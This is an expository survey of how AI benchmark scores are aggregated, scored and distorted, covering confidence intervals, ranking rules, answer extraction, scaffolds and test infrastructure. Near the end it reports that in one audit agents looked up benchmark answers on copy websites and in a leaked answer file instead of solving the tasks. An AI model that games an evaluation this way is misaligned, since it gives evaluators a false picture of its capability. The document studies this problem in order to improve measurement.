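A confidence interval covers only the kinds of variation the tester sampled. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of items. A system that answers every item correctly will then score about 95%. Adding more items with the same rate of key errors would narrow the interval around 95%, and the true value of 100% would eventually fall well outside it.

Graders can cause a similar error. Many benchmarks use a second language model to judge the answers, and AAIMES Network warns that such judges can systematically push results in one direction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the sources of variance in tests of this type. When a judge favours a particular system, only adding more judges, not more items, reduces the error.

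The choice of scaffold limits claims about the underlying model in the same way. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted mixed-effects models to results from 22 agent benchmarks, with extra terms for AI models that do better with some scaffolds or on some tasks. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because most benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the scores for models alone by at most about 0.10.

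Leaked items are harder to detect from the results. If a model has seen the questions and answers in training, its score may be high and the interval narrow, but neither predicts how it will do on new questions. AAIMES Network recommends that benchmark makers keep some items private and use the score on those as a check. The public and private questions differ, so the tester has to use the wider unpaired interval for the gap between the two scores, and may miss a moderate leak if the private set is small.

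## Statistical theory: how scores on many tasks become one number

Developers often test a system on many tasks and report an aggregate score, one number that combines the results. The choice of rule for combining them can determine which system ranks first, even when every measurement is exact.

### Two examples

Suppose computer A takes 10 seconds to run one program and 100 seconds to run another, while computer B takes 20 and 50. An analyst might put the programs on one scale by dividing each time by A's time on the same program. B's ratios are then 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% slower than A. Dividing by B's times instead gives A ratios of 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower than B.

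Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for such ratios. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The ratios 2 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 1, so A and B tie whichever computer is the reference. Changing the reference multiplies every computer's geometric mean by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

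Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that this measure is consistent but "consistently wrong". Someone who runs both programs waits 110 seconds with A and 70 with B, so B is faster. Smith reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace in which one program made up 60% of the workload and the other 40%. One processor was the slowest of three by average time (38, against 28 and 32) but the fastest by geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 and 30.3). Smith advised adding up the times before dividing by a reference.

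Total time is the better measure for a user who knows the workload, but it gives most of the weight to long programs. Halving the time of a one-second program improves the geometric mean as much as halving the time of a one-hour program. This equal weighting is defensible when nobody knows how often users will run each program.

The same kind of conflict arises with test scores. Suppose system A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, and system B scores 60, 55 and 55. A has the higher mean, 63.3 against 56.7. But B comes first on two of the three tasks, so it has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. The two measures disagree because the mean includes the size of A's 30-point lead on the first task, while the average rank includes only the fact that A came first.

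### Eight ways to combine results

| Rule | Calculation | What it assumes | What it hides | Can a new competitor change the order of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores divided by their number | A point is worth the same on every task | Failures that one large success offsets | No |
| Median | Middle score | The middle task is representative | Zeros on nearly half the tasks | No |
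| Interquartile mean | Mean of the middle half of the scores | Extreme scores are uninformative | The best and worst quarters | No |
| Geometric mean | *n*th root of the product | Equal percentage gains are equally valuable, and all scores are positive | Total time or cost | No |
| Average rank | Mean finishing position | Only the order on each task matters | Margins | Yes |
| Win rate | Share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins | Every opponent matters equally | Margins, and which opponents it beat | Yes |
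| Elo-type rating | A strength for each system that best explains its wins and losses | One strength per system predicts every match | Opponents that suit or trouble a system | Yes |
| Item response model | An ability for each system and a difficulty for each item | One ability explains the results on all items | Uneven strengths | In some versions |

The first four answers hold only if the scores have fixed scales. If testers rescale each task using the best and worst systems in the comparison, adding a new system can change the order of the others under those rules too.

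*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a model to a ranking can reorder the models already in it. The researchers used results from HELM, a suite of tests that measures several qualities of each model, on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. For each subject, they averaged the models' ranks on accuracy, speed and brevity. On the world history questions, adding Llama-2 to the 15 models already ranked moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped a place on speed. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. The mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure, produces the same rankings as the average rank, so it has the same weakness.

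Elo-type ratings come from chess. If A's rating is *R*ₐ and B's is *R*ᵦ, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A 100-point rating lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Suppose A beats B in six of ten games, then A wins five of ten games against C while B wins nine of ten against C. A has 11 wins in total and B has 13. When every pair plays equally often, the ratings that best fit all the games rank players by total wins, so B ranks above A despite losing to A more often than it won.

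Item response models come from educational testing. A common version gives a system with ability θ a probability of solving an item equal to

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

where *d* is the item's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. The mixed model in the previous section is close to the simplest version, in which *a* is the same for every item. If every system answers every item, that version ranks systems by their number of correct answers, and a newcomer cannot change the order. If *a* varies, items that separate systems sharply count for more. Those weights depend on which systems took part, so a newcomer can change the order. The main attraction of these models is that they can compare systems that answered different items, provided that the items or systems overlap enough.

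Comparing systems two at a time keeps other systems from affecting each result, but the results may not form a ranking. On the formal logic questions in HELM, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule would have to produce a consistent order from any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, let no single ranking always decide, and compare A with B without regard to the other options. The theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because they use the size of each gap as well as its direction, but averaging requires gaps that are comparable across tasks. Rankings can also be combined consistently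 when they follow certain patterns. One such pattern guarantees that majority comparisons produce a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found that it held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

### Scales and hidden weights

Any average of task scores gives each task a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. Suppose one task has 900 items and another has 100. Model A solves 80% of the large task and 50% of the small one, while model B solves 75% and 90%. If the tester pools all the items, A wins by 77.0% to 76.5%, because the large task has nine-tenths of the weight. If the tester averages the two percentages, B wins by 82.5% to 65%. Many reports call both figures "average accuracy".

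The spread of scores also acts as a weight. If all systems score between 88 and 92 on one task and between 20 and 80 on another, the second task largely determines their order in a simple average. Testers can equalise the spread by normalizing the scores:

normalized score = (score − low) / (high − low)

If *low* and *high* are the worst and best scores in the field, both tasks run from 0 to 1, but a one-point gain or error on the narrow task then counts 15 times as much as one on the wide task. Fixed reference points, such as random guessing and human performance, at least keep the scale the same when new systems arrive.

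Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that normalization can reverse a close result. On the leaderboard of VTAB, a benchmark with 19 image tasks, the top two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6% before normalization, and 88.4 and 89.5 after it. The 95% interval for the gap between the two models included zero on the original scale and just reached zero on the normalized one, which suggests that the leaderboard could not separate them. The researchers also varied the weights of the task categories, and the model in sixth place came first when they gave most of the weight to tasks such as judging an object's orientation or depth.

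### Comparing methods on many datasets

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommended comparing methods by rank because scores on different datasets can be on incomparable scales. Demšar reviewed papers from a leading machine learning conference from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 that compared learning methods. Depending on the year, between 26% and 53% of these papers included a statistical procedure for an overall comparison. Many researchers tested every pair of methods separately, which makes some false discoveries likely. Few averaged accuracy over datasets, and Demšar agreed with avoiding this because a point may mean different things on different datasets and one extreme result can dominate the average.

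Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. The researcher ranks the datasets by the size of the gap between the methods, then adds up the ranks of the datasets on which each method did better. Demšar's example compared a decision-tree program with one tuned setting to the untuned program on 14 datasets. The rank sums were 93 for the tuned program and 12 for the untuned one. If the two were equally good, the smaller sum would be 21 or less at most 5% of the time, so the tuned program was significantly better.

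For more than two methods, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With *k* methods, *N* datasets and average ranks *R*ⱼ, the statistic is

χ² = (12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))) × (Σ*R*ⱼ² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4)

Demšar compared four versions of the program, whose average ranks were 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96. If the versions performed equally, each would have an average rank of about 2.5. The test statistic was 9.28, high enough to conclude that the versions were not all equal. But the follow-up test for specific pairs required a gap of 1.25 between average ranks, and the largest gap was 1.18, so Demšar could not identify which versions differed.

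This follow-up test became common in machine learning, but it has the same weakness as average ranks because its result for two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) constructs an example in which methods A and B tie exactly. A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, and B does the reverse. After three more methods join the comparison, A and B have average ranks of 2.0 and 3.5, and the test finds a significant difference between them. The paper also places two real classifiers in ten different groups of four, and the test finds a significant difference between them in seven groups but not in the other three. The paper recommends the Wilcoxon test for each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) still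 applies the Friedman test to a competition between optimization algorithms, and notes that corrections for many comparisons make differences harder to detect.

### Few runs on many tasks

Demšar's tests assume that each dataset yields a reliable score. In reinforcement learning, a score can vary widely from one training run to the next, and researchers rarely have enough computing power for many runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of processor time.

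One study trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows two to three hours of play per game. It then drew small groups of those runs to see what a researcher with a normal budget might have reported. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and given only the median score across games. That median varied so much that detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The published medians put the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER might be better.

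A single extreme score can inflate the mean. Atari researchers usually set random play to 0 and average human play to 1. On one game, James Bond, two algorithms scored above 50. In a mean over 55 games, that result adds more than 0.9 to each algorithm's score, almost as much as playing every game at human level. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommended the interquartile mean, which is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and varies less from sample to sample than the median. But it discards the worst quarter of results, so a reader who worries about rare failures needs to check those results separately.

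They also recommended a confidence interval from the stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task. Suppose an algorithm has four runs on each of two tasks, with normalized scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on one and 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 5.0 on the other. The single score of 5.0 raises the mean of all eight to 1.09. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 0.575.

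1. For each task separately, draw four scores at random from its four runs, putting each score back before the next draw. One result might be 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 for one task and 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 5.0 for the other.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the eight drawn scores, here 0.55.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 1,000.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

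Drawing within each task keeps an easy task from appearing more often than a hard one. In checks on Atari 100k, the intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

Agarwal and colleagues applied their methods to other benchmarks and found many claimed advances doubtful. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they calculated the probability that a supposedly better algorithm would beat its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. This probability was only 50–70% for a number of published improvements. On the full Atari benchmark, algorithms ranked differently by median score than by interquartile mean.

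Researchers in other areas have adopted the method. In *GEO-Bench*, Lacoste, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) ask users of their 12 satellite-image tasks to train each model with at least ten seeds, report the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap interval, and publish the result for every seed. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the same two statistics for algorithms that manage radio networks.

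Agarwal and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals by resampling training runs, while Longjohn and colleagues resampled the test items within each task and kept the trained models fixed. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Demšar's tests, by contrast, treat the datasets as the sample. A report should therefore state whether its intervals come from resampling runs, items or tasks.

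Longjohn and colleagues also show how a small task can cause most of the uncertainty in an average. In their example, two models, A and B, take tests of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. They score equally on the two large tests, but B leads by 7.5 points on the small one. B's average lead is therefore 2.5 points, with a bootstrap interval from about −1 to 6. The small test has a third of the weight in the average but accounts for about 97% of the variance in B's average lead.

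They then fitted a Bayesian model, whose interval for the difference excluded zero and correctly put B ahead, since B's true accuracy in the example was higher. But their prior already put B at 52.5% and A at 50%, with as much influence on each task as 4,000 test answers. If the prior had put both at 50%, B's estimated lead would have shrunk to about 0.1 points. Bayesian models can stabilise results from small tasks, but readers need to see the prior.

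### One number or a breakdown

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue that aggregate scores hide the information people need to decide where a system is safe to use. In one of their examples, a program classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised the score without changing the program. In another example, a breast-cancer screening system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six found.

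Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to break results down by features that might affect performance, and benchmark designers to vary those features systematically. They also want researchers to explain how they combined scores and to publish the result and description of every item. In an analysis they cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Item-level results would let readers apply their own weights, check a different aggregate or make the paired comparisons in the previous section. Breakdowns also have drawbacks, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Labelling items takes work, and someone who examines many small groups will find some differences by chance.

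The usual reply is that people need one number to make a decision. A buyer has to choose one model, and few buyers will study results from dozens of tests. Smith accepted in 1988 that people would use single numbers despite the objections, and concluded that they should at least use a good one, which for Smith meant one whose weights match the user's work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* follows a similar idea, with separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance.

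A single number loses less information when results on different tasks rise and fall together. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examines 16 systems on a large collection of agent benchmarks. The best single weighted combination of scores captured 67.1% of the variance between systems when each benchmark had one score, but only 32.0% when individual tasks were used. One number can therefore summarize a system's general standing fairly well but still be a poor guide to how it will do on a particular job. Publishing the aggregate with its breakdown informs readers about both, and takes little extra work once the tests are complete.

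### A current composite index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of language models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the following design for version 5.0.1, in which four categories each count for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Weight | Items | Attempts per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | 1 |
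| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

Publishing the weights is good practice and lets readers work out how much each item contributes. CritPt's 40 problems together carry the same weight as HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, so each CritPt problem counts 25 times as much as an HLE-Diamond question. The total can also hide uneven performance across areas. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

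AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-type rating. To include this rating in an average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a 100-point rating lead adds 0.75 points to the index. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins, so later models cannot change the index scores of earlier ones, but models that joined at different times were rated against different opponents. The tests also change between versions, and version 4.1.1 uses a largely different set, so a quoted score needs its version number.

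Publishers of such indexes can show uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a lower and an upper limit with each model's score on its composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis puts 95% intervals on its image and video leaderboards. For the Intelligence Index, the table above allows a rough estimate of the error from the choice of items. The variance of a weighted average of independent scores is the sum of each score's variance times its squared weight. The standard error is about 1.1 index points if success chances are evenly spread across items, as Miller assumes, and any error in the AA-Briefcase rating is ignored. A 95% interval would extend about 2.2 points either way, and an unpaired comparison could distinguish two models only if they differed by at least about 3 points. About 94% of the variance in the index score comes from the two coding tests,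 Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which carry half of the weight but have only 308 items in total.

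## Experiments that change the test and keep the model

The standard errors in the previous sections assume a fixed protocol. Researchers can measure how much the protocol matters by testing one model twice and changing a single part of the test in between. They need repeated runs to interpret the result, because scores also vary when the test stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

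### One exam, three scoring programs

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard for open language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, investigated by testing eight models on the same questions with three programs, each of which put five solved examples before every question. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes what the company found.

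The benchmark creators' original program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Stanford's HELM lets the model generate an answer and checks whether it is the right letter. If the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", HELM marks the answer wrong, but the original program considers only the four letters and can still mark it right. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, at the time, compared the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. Six of the eight models scored as follows, in percent.

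| Model | Original program | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The LM Evaluation Harness lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weak ones, so adding a constant does not convert one kind of score into the other. Falcon-7B scores near chance in the first column and clearly above chance in the last.

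The three programs also worded their prompts slightly differently. For example, one left out the line naming the subject, and two put "Question:" before the question. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of the scoring method. But the original program and HELM also used different prompts, and their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points, so the full-text comparison is the more likely cause of the large gap.

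EleutherAI's contributors later changed their harness to match the original program, so a report should give the harness's version and what the harness compares, as well as its name. Hugging Face published the exact code version of all three programs. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) went further and published every raw prompt and prediction. It used the same five examples per subject for all models, and the same prompts for all except Claude.

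### One name for two quantities

Two programs can also agree on every measurement and still print different numbers. Batzner and colleagues show this for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. The calculation starts from the total loss *L*, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual text. It then divides by the number of units *N* and takes the exponential:

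perplexity = e^(*L*/*N*)

Lower perplexity is better. Researchers who compress models often compute perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check how much damage the compression did. Some of their scripts average the loss over tokens, whereas the LM Evaluation Harness averages it over words or bytes. With the same total loss, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who found these figures in two different papers could conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, although both describe the same uncompressed model.

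The gap was smaller for OPT-6.7B, which scored 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Since the loss is the same in each pair, the figures imply that Llama-2-7B used about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT-6.7B about 1.05. Writing "per token" or "per word" next to the number would prevent the confusion.

### Reruns that changed more than the researchers intended

Batzner and colleagues also reran published HELM tests on their own machines, with three older models and 14 benchmarks. They converted the published and new results to one format and compared the scores item by item. Most scores matched, and the researchers traced the largest differences to three causes.

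In the Entity-Matching benchmark, a model judges whether two product listings describe the same product. HELM picks 1,000 pairs from a table with a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The old and new tests had no items in common. HELM numbered the items from 1 to 1,000 both times, so anyone who matched the results by number would have compared answers to different questions. Readers can detect this only if a report lists library versions or publishes the items.

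On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia-6.9B's published answers were all empty and scored zero, while its local answers contained text and earned a few points. HELM had sent the original requests to a commercial hosting service. Each answer from that service began with a line break, which HELM used as the signal to stop, so the answers came out empty. The local run used different software to serve the model. Naming the hosting service would have helped readers look for the cause.

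The third cause was randomness. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of each model's scores agreed. The protocol sampled five answers at a temperature of 1.0, so a reader who knows the temperature would expect some disagreement.

### From the model's text to an answer

When a model writes whole sentences, the harness needs a rule for finding the answer in them. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, examined such rules on FLARE, the set of financial tasks behind the benchmarks PIXIU and FinBen. In the Financial PhraseBank task, the model labels the sentiment of a sentence from the financial news. FLARE's code goes through its list of permitted labels in order and returns the first one that occurs anywhere in the model's text. The LM Evaluation Harness, on which FLARE's developers built their code, returns the label that occurs earliest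 in the text. If a model writes "Neutral, because the sentence contains no positive news", FLARE's rule records "positive", because that label is first in its list, and the LM Evaluation Harness's rule records "neutral".

Cao and colleagues applied both rules to the same saved outputs, so the model, prompt and text stayed the same. Accuracy differed by as much as 42 points between the rules. On Financial PhraseBank, EuroLLM-9B scored 37.1% under FLARE's rule and 62.3% under the other. A small DeepSeek model did worse under the other rule, scoring 12.3% instead of 37.4%. Always giving the most common label would score 59.5%, and four of the seven models scored below that under one rule and above it under the other.

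The researchers recommend that a report give three figures with such a score:

- *Coverage:* the share of outputs that contain at least one permitted label.
- *Ambiguity rate, M:* the share of outputs that contain two or more different permitted labels.
- *Floor:* the score of a program that always gives the most common answer.

M limits how much the choice of rule can matter. Call a rule admissible if it only returns labels that occur in the text, and returns nothing only when no label occurs. If an output contains exactly one label, every admissible rule must return it. If it contains none, every admissible rule returns nothing. Two admissible rules can therefore disagree only on outputs with several labels, so for any two rules A and B

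|accuracy of A − accuracy of B| ≤ M

If M is 0, all admissible rules extract the same answers, so the score does not depend on which one the tester used. Cao and colleagues call such a score certified.

The bound can be tightened because an ambiguous output that does not contain the correct label is wrong under every admissible rule. Only outputs that contain both the correct label and another one can change the score. Suppose that, out of 100 outputs, 70 contain one label, 20 contain several and 10 contain none. The label is correct in 50 of the 70 outputs with one label, and 15 of the 20 outputs with several labels include the correct one. Coverage is 90%, M is 20%, and accuracy can range from 50% to 65% depending on the rule.

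A certificate means little when coverage is low. Of 46 combinations of model, task and prompt format, ten were certified, but four of those had coverage below 5%. The rules agreed on those four because there was almost nothing to extract. For example, one DeepSeek model had to classify 200 loan applicants as good or bad risks and never named either label, so every admissible rule gives it 0%. FLARE's own code for this task is not admissible, because it records "good" when it finds no answer. Since 66% of the applicants were good risks, the model scored 66.0%. The LM Evaluation Harness also has a fallback, which looks for single letters. It counted codes such as "A11" in the applicants' data as the answer "A" and gave the model 65.5%.

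Stricter matching can also mark correct answers wrong. In FLARE's Headlines task, the code counts an answer as "Yes" only if the output is exactly that word. When one model correctly answered "Yes" but repeated the word after a few line breaks, the code recorded "No". A model that never produces the exact word gets 0.5995 on the benchmark's metric. Nine of the 34 scores that FLARE's developers had published for this task equal that value to four decimal places. Cao and colleagues reran five of these nine models and found that none had ever written exactly "Yes".

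The experiments used only open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may follow the required format more often, and GPT-4, Gemini and ChatGPT were among the four published entries that scored above the floor on Headlines. Either way, the three recommended figures need almost no extra computing, because a tester can calculate them from saved outputs.

### Reworded requests, altered data and failing tools

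In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions under which agents work. The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An earlier version covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The team used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the airline tasks from τ-Bench. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, which left 26.

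They ran every task five times without changes. They then made three kinds of change, one at a time.

- *Rewording:* GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce.
- *Altered environment:* the names of data fields and the formats of dates and times changed, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".
- *Faults:* a program simulated time-outs, server errors and similar failures in 20% of the agent's calls to its tools.

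The robustness score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents over both benchmarks, which gives these ranges and medians:

| Change | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Altered environment | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

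At the median, rewording would lower an accuracy of 60% to about 52%. The losses were larger on GAIA, where one agent kept only 70% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misreads an airline request still takes one of a few valid database actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can run the wrong web search. Readers could see this sensitivity if a report gave the exact instructions and the accuracy for several wordings.

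Rabanser and colleagues found that agents cope with technical failures better than with casual phrasing, which they call counterintuitive, but the two tests were not equally severe. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) then reach the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls, so the agent will naturally score close to 1.

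Capping scores at 1 also biases them downward. If a change has no effect, chance will raise the accuracy about as often as it lowers it, but the formula discards the increases. The average score will therefore be slightly below 1, especially on a benchmark with only 26 tasks. A score of 0.96 is weak evidence that a change did harm, whereas 0.76 is much harder to explain by chance.

The five unchanged runs show how much an agent's results vary without any intervention. For a task that an agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0.36 if four out of five succeed. The agents' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. The formula in their preprint mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the mistake, which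 they could do only because the researchers had published the formula.

### Scaffolds and internet access

Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so their results do not show how much the scaffold matters. Batzner and colleagues collected results that do. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the findings of scientific papers, two Claude models ran in two scaffolds:

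| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

All four percentages are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the test had 45 tasks. If so, Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks after the change of scaffold, far more than chance would explain. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer, which could be luck. Opus 4.5 had failed more than half of the benchmark with CORE-Agent, but after seeing its result with Claude Code and correcting a few grading errors by hand, the team behind Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* declared the benchmark solved.

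A model does not always score higher in its own developer's scaffold. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 34.0% in the independent scaffold OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in both OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex, but 36.6% in the benchmark's own scaffold. Because of such differences, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software.

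Agents with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers instead of solving its tasks. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA scaffold, it found many cases where agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The scaffold also let agents read a file containing the correct answer. The team blocked both routes, but at the same time it fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file, so comparing scores from before and after the audit does not isolate the effect of the leaks.

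Cursor, which sells a coding agent, made a more direct comparison. It reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual with each repository's history removed and the network blocked except for package downloads. It reports a growing gap between these scores and those from the standard harness. Both benchmarks take their tasks from public repositories, where an agent may find the original programmers' solution. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own benchmark of non-public code as the alternative. A list of the websites and files the agent could reach would let readers check whether such a shortcut existed.

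### The test machine

An agent that writes software also has to run it, so the memory, processor time and hours available on the test machine are part of the test. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that, in internal experiments at Anthropic, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous machine settings. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap is wider than the margin between many neighbouring entries at the top of leaderboards.

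How a tester enforces a resource limit can matter as much as the limit itself. According to ZenML, Anthropic's setup used the benchmark's resource figures for each task as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit. With no slack between the two, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

The developers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted the study's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processor capacity, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Agents hit fewer time-outs and errors than in version 3.0. The developers also repaired some tasks and removed those that had become too easy, so a change in a model's score between versions could have several causes. A report should give the version, the limits, and how many attempts failed because of a limit rather than a wrong answer.

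Researchers who trained programs on Atari games had a similar problem years earlier. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, pointed out that papers reported scores on the same games under different settings. For example, some ended an episode when the player lost a life, and others only when the game was over. The game software was also deterministic, so the same moves always led to the same result. A program that memorised sequences of moves without looking at the screen could therefore do well. Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions", where the software ignores the player's new move 25% of the time and repeats the previous one. The memorising program did much worse under this rule.

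### Whether rankings survive

A reader who only wants to know which system is better may not care that every score shifts. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has studied why benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws. Part of his answer is that rankings can be stable when scores are not. He and Olawale Salaudeen built ImageNot, an image collection as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content, and trained well-known network designs on it from scratch. The accuracies changed, but the designs ranked in the same order.

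Recent evidence from agents partly supports this. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.958. This means an agent typically moved about one and a half places, so a reader can safely tell the top of such a table from the bottom, but not first place from second.

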